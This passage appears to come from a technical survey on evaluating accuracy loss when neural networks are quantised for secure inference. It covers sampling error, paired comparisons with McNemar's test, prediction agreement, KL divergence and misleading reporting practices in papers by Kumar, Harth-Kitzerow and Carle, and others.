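These accuracy runs were almost certainly done in the clear. One secure prediction took 25.9 seconds, so 50,000 would have taken 15 days, and all nineteen settings in Kumar and colleagues' plot of accuracy against fractional bits would have taken more than nine months. The secure accuracy was probably almost the same, because with 12 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring, truncation should fail only about once in every 100,000 images.

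In ZKTorch, a 2025 proof system by Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 0.42 points of accuracy with 10 bits of quantisation. That is about twenty times the loss for Kumar and colleagues' ResNet-50, which used 12 fractional bits.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A change of 0.02 percentage points on 50,000 images is 10 images, or between 6 and 14 allowing for rounding. This is the exact loss on those images, but estimating the loss on future images requires statistics, because a different 50,000 would have given slightly different results.

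If a model has accuracy p on a random sample of n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on all images of that kind. For p = 0.7645 and n = 50,000 it is 0.19 points, nearly ten times the reported change. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.27 points. A 95% interval, about two standard errors in each direction, would then run from a loss of 0.55 points to a gain of 0.51.

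A paired comparison is much more precise. Both versions classify the same images, and an image that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. Only two counts matter: the number b of images that only the original gets right, and the number c that only the quantised model gets right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c)/n.

Kumar and colleagues report neither count. Suppose that b + c is 500. The following table would then match their top-1 figures.

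| | Quantised model right | Quantised model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 37,980 | 255 |
| Original wrong | 245 | 11,520 |

The loss is 10 images, with a standard error of √500, or about 22 images. In percentage points, the loss is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.045, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.11. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such counts, compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Here the statistic is 100/500 = 0.2, far too small to indicate a real difference. With b + c = 500, b and c would have to differ by at least 44 to reach that threshold.

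The precision depends heavily on the assumed 500.

| Images only one model gets right | Standard error | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 points | −0.01 to 0.05 points |
| 500 | 0.045 points | −0.07 to 0.11 points |
| 5,000 | 0.141 points | −0.26 to 0.30 points |

In the last row, quantisation changes whether the model is right on one image in ten, yet accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. The two published accuracies are not enough to distinguish these cases, but anyone with the predictions can count b and c in seconds.

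The same method suggests that ZKTorch's loss is real. If its test used all 50,000 images, b − c is 209. Chance could explain that difference only if there were more than 11,000 images that just one version got right, which is implausible for a lightly rounded network.

### What 128 images can show

Harth-Kitzerow and Carle measured ImageNet accuracy under the actual protocol, but on only 128 images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for a sample of this size is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points.

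The floating-point VGG-16 classified 106 of the 128 images correctly, or 82.81%. PyTorch, the source of the pretrained weights, lists 71.59% for this model on the full validation set. A random sample of 128 images would give a score this high only about once in 400 attempts. AlexNet also scored above its listed accuracy, at 62.50% compared with 56.52%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

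The sample was therefore probably easier than average. The paper does not explain how it was chosen. The program may have read the images class by class, as PyTorch's usual loader does when shuffling is off. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the first 128 would show only tench, goldfish and great white sharks. The figure of over 80% is not a reliable measure of a secure VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet.

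The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, because an easy sample raises the accuracy of both. But 128 images can rule out only large losses. If no predictions changed, one could be 95% confident that the two versions would disagree on fewer than 2.3% of similar images. A significance test could also miss a sizeable loss. If the secure model got five images wrong that the original got right, and none the other way round, accuracy would fall by 3.9 points. Yet by an exact version of McNemar's test, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance alone would be 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold.

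### Agreement, distance and divergence

Agreement is the share of images for which both versions predict the same class, whether or not it is correct. In the example with 500 images, the two versions might also choose different wrong classes for 600 of the 11,520 images that both get wrong. Agreement would then be 97.8%, although accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points. Accuracy can never change by more than the share of predictions that differ. Agreement also requires no labels, so a hospital could measure it on its own scans before relying on the secure version.

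The changed predictions may also be concentrated in a few classes. If the 255 newly misclassified images included 25 from each of ten classes, the quantised model would newly fail on half the test images in those classes. Overall accuracy would barely change if gains in other classes offset these errors. The owner of a medical classifier should therefore compare the two models' results for each disease.

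Comparing the two models' output scores can show errors that are too small to change a prediction. If no score is off by more than e, the predicted class can change only when the original's two highest scores are less than 2e apart. The owner can count such images from the floating-point run alone. Harth-Kitzerow and Carle found a largest error of 0.012 for VGG-16, so only images with a gap below 0.024 are at risk. The smallest gap they found among the top five scores, 0.22, seems too large to be typical, because the fourth- and fifth-highest scores among 1,000 classes are often closer than that. A full validation set would therefore probably contain some images at risk.

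To find the cause of an accuracy loss, the owner compares the two models' activations after every layer, using the same relative error as in the simulation check. If the error jumps from 0.1% to 40% at one layer, that layer probably has the wrong range. Errors also carry over from earlier layers, so it helps to repeat the test with each layer receiving the original model's activations as input. But a layer can look harmless in this second test and still fail in combination with others, as the normalisation tables of Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

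When a model outputs probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far they have moved. If the original gives the possible answers probabilities pᵢ and the quantised model gives them qᵢ, the divergence is

Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 when the floating-point and quantised models give identical probabilities. Suppose quantisation changes the probabilities of three classes from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The divergence is 0.023, and the predicted class stays the same. If they change from 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19 to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, the divergence is only 0.00025, but the predicted class changes. Divergence therefore can't replace a measure of how often the two models predict the same class. Divergence matters most when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which patients to examine first.

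Yoon and colleagues measured both for language models on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. The next table compares quantised versions with the original. Top-five overlap is the average share of the original's five most likely next tokens that are also in the quantised model's top five.

| Model | Divergence, 16 bits | Divergence, 12 bits | Top-five overlap, 16 bits | Top-five overlap, 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
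| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.004 | 0.041 | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.215 | 93.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.552 | 96.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.005 | 0.100 | 95.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.005 | 0.105 | 96.0% | 84.9% |

Perplexity would have understated the accuracy loss in some of the 12-bit models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 12-bit weights and activations raised perplexity by only 3%, from 8.39 to 8.67, but changed about 15% of the top-five tokens.

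Very small divergences may be noise. On a second collection of texts, adding lookup tables to the 16-bit Qwen2.5-7B appeared to reduce its divergence from 0.019 to 0.014. More approximation should not bring a model closer to the original, so the 16-bit floating-point simulation probably caused part of the divergence in both cases. Comparing two floating-point runs that add numbers in different orders would show how much divergence to expect without quantisation.

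The right measure also depends on what the model is for. Yoon and colleagues consider a proof that a text was probably in a model's training data, based on the average log-probability of the text's least likely tokens. They therefore compared the 20% of tokens to which each version assigned the lowest probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, these selections overlapped by 98% at 16 bits but by only 76% at 12 bits. A measure based on the most likely tokens could have missed this drop.

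### How reported accuracies mislead

Choosing the number of fractional bits on the same images later used to measure accuracy makes the result look slightly too good. Kumar and colleagues tune this setting on validation images and mention no separate images for the final figures. Suppose ten settings are equally accurate, and for each there are about 500 images that either the quantised model or the original classifies correctly, but not both. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear about 0.07 points more accurate than it is. Neighbouring settings make many of the same errors, so the true bias should be smaller, but it could still explain much of the 0.08 points that DenseNet-121 seemed to gain from rounding. The owner can avoid the problem by choosing the setting on one half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other.

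Some papers give the accuracy of a different model from the one they run securely. Alvarez-Valle and colleagues securely ran a 3D-UNet that outlines tumours and organs in CT scans. They cite an earlier study in which the model's outlines matched experts' outlines about as closely as experts' outlines matched one another, but they report no accuracy for the fixed-point version. For their chest X-ray classifier, they report "no loss in classification accuracy" without giving figures. Dalskov and colleagues likewise relied on TensorFlow's published accuracies for their 8-bit MobileNets.

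Changing the network before measuring the baseline also hides a loss. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Harth-Kitzerow and Carle replaced max pooling with average pooling, which is much faster under MPC. They trained twelve pairs of ResNets to measure the effect, and average accuracy fell from 72.59% to 71.00%. Their later comparisons exclude this 1.6-point drop because they use the average-pooling networks as the baseline.

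Retraining also adds noise to accuracy comparisons. ResNet-50 with average pooling and the same optimiser reached 72.04% in the pooling experiment and 73.34% in the truncation experiment. This 1.3-point difference is larger than many reported quantisation losses, so comparing separately trained networks requires several training runs of each.

A weak baseline can make a secure system look more useful than it is. The tests on these low-accuracy CIFAR-10 networks don't show whether a better network would tolerate rounding equally well. The same question applies to ImageNet, for which PyTorch now offers ResNet-50 weights with an accuracy of 80.9%, more than four points above the baseline of Kumar and colleagues.

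Tests without real random shares can miss truncation failures altogether, as Piranha's did. Even with real shares, a short test can miss rare ones. It takes about 3,000 images without a failure to show that fewer than 0.1% of images are affected. Calculating the failure probability from the size of the modulus is better for ruling out very rare failures.

### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

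"No significant loss" can mean that a test found no statistically significant difference or that the loss is too small to matter. A test with too few images can easily miss a real loss. Showing that the loss is too small to matter requires setting the largest acceptable loss before the test and finding that the 95% confidence interval for the measured loss stays below it.

The acceptable accuracy loss depends on the application. MLPerf, the benchmark suite that ZKTorch used, requires ResNet-50 submissions to keep 99% of the reference accuracy. This allows a loss of 0.76 percentage points, or 382 of the 50,000 images. ZKTorch lost 0.42 points, which is within this limit. A photo-sorting service could probably accept a loss of this size, but a hospital might want a stricter limit for missed diagnoses than for false alarms.

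The limit determines how many images are needed. Suppose that exactly one of the quantised and floating-point models is right on 1% of images. The next table gives the number of images needed for a 95% interval of a given width, and how long they would take at 25.9 seconds each.

| Width of the interval | Images | Time under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 1,537 | 11 hours |
| ±0.2 points | 9,604 | 2.9 days |
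| ±0.1 points | 38,416 | 11.5 days |

An overnight run is therefore enough to show that a secure ResNet-50 loses no more than about half a percentage point of accuracy, provided the true loss is close to zero. For a tighter bound, it makes more sense to run the quantised model in the clear on all 50,000 images and use the protocol on a smaller random sample to check that the predictions agree.

### Comparing one system with another

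Accuracy also affects comparisons of speed, because a system that simplifies the model can run faster without a better protocol. Das and colleagues examined this problem for transformers by recording the conditions under which each of 62 private inference systems achieved its main result. They compared all 1,891 pairs of systems on eight points, including the threat model, the workload, the network connection and fidelity to the original model.

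Only one pair matched on all eight checks, and in that pair one system was a reimplementation of the other. Fidelity conflicted in 999 pairs, for example when one system computed the original model exactly and the other approximated it. The fidelity check alone removed 118 of the 395 pairs with compatible workloads. For 17 of the 62 systems, Das and colleagues attributed the reported gain mainly to a change in the workload or the model rather than to better cryptography.

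Requiring a match on all eight points is strict, and a reader could often learn something from a pair that fails on one of them. Of the 395 pairs, 339 failed because of an actual conflict and only 55 because a paper had left something out. The classification involved some judgement. A language model that independently read the papers agreed with 70% of the recorded entries, and after checking the disagreements Das and colleagues corrected 4% of them.

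The scheme is too coarse for accuracy because it does not compare how much the systems lose. Two approximate systems match on fidelity even if one loses 0.1 points and the other loses 5. Adding the number of test examples and the counts b and c would fix this for classifiers by letting readers calculate the loss and its uncertainty.
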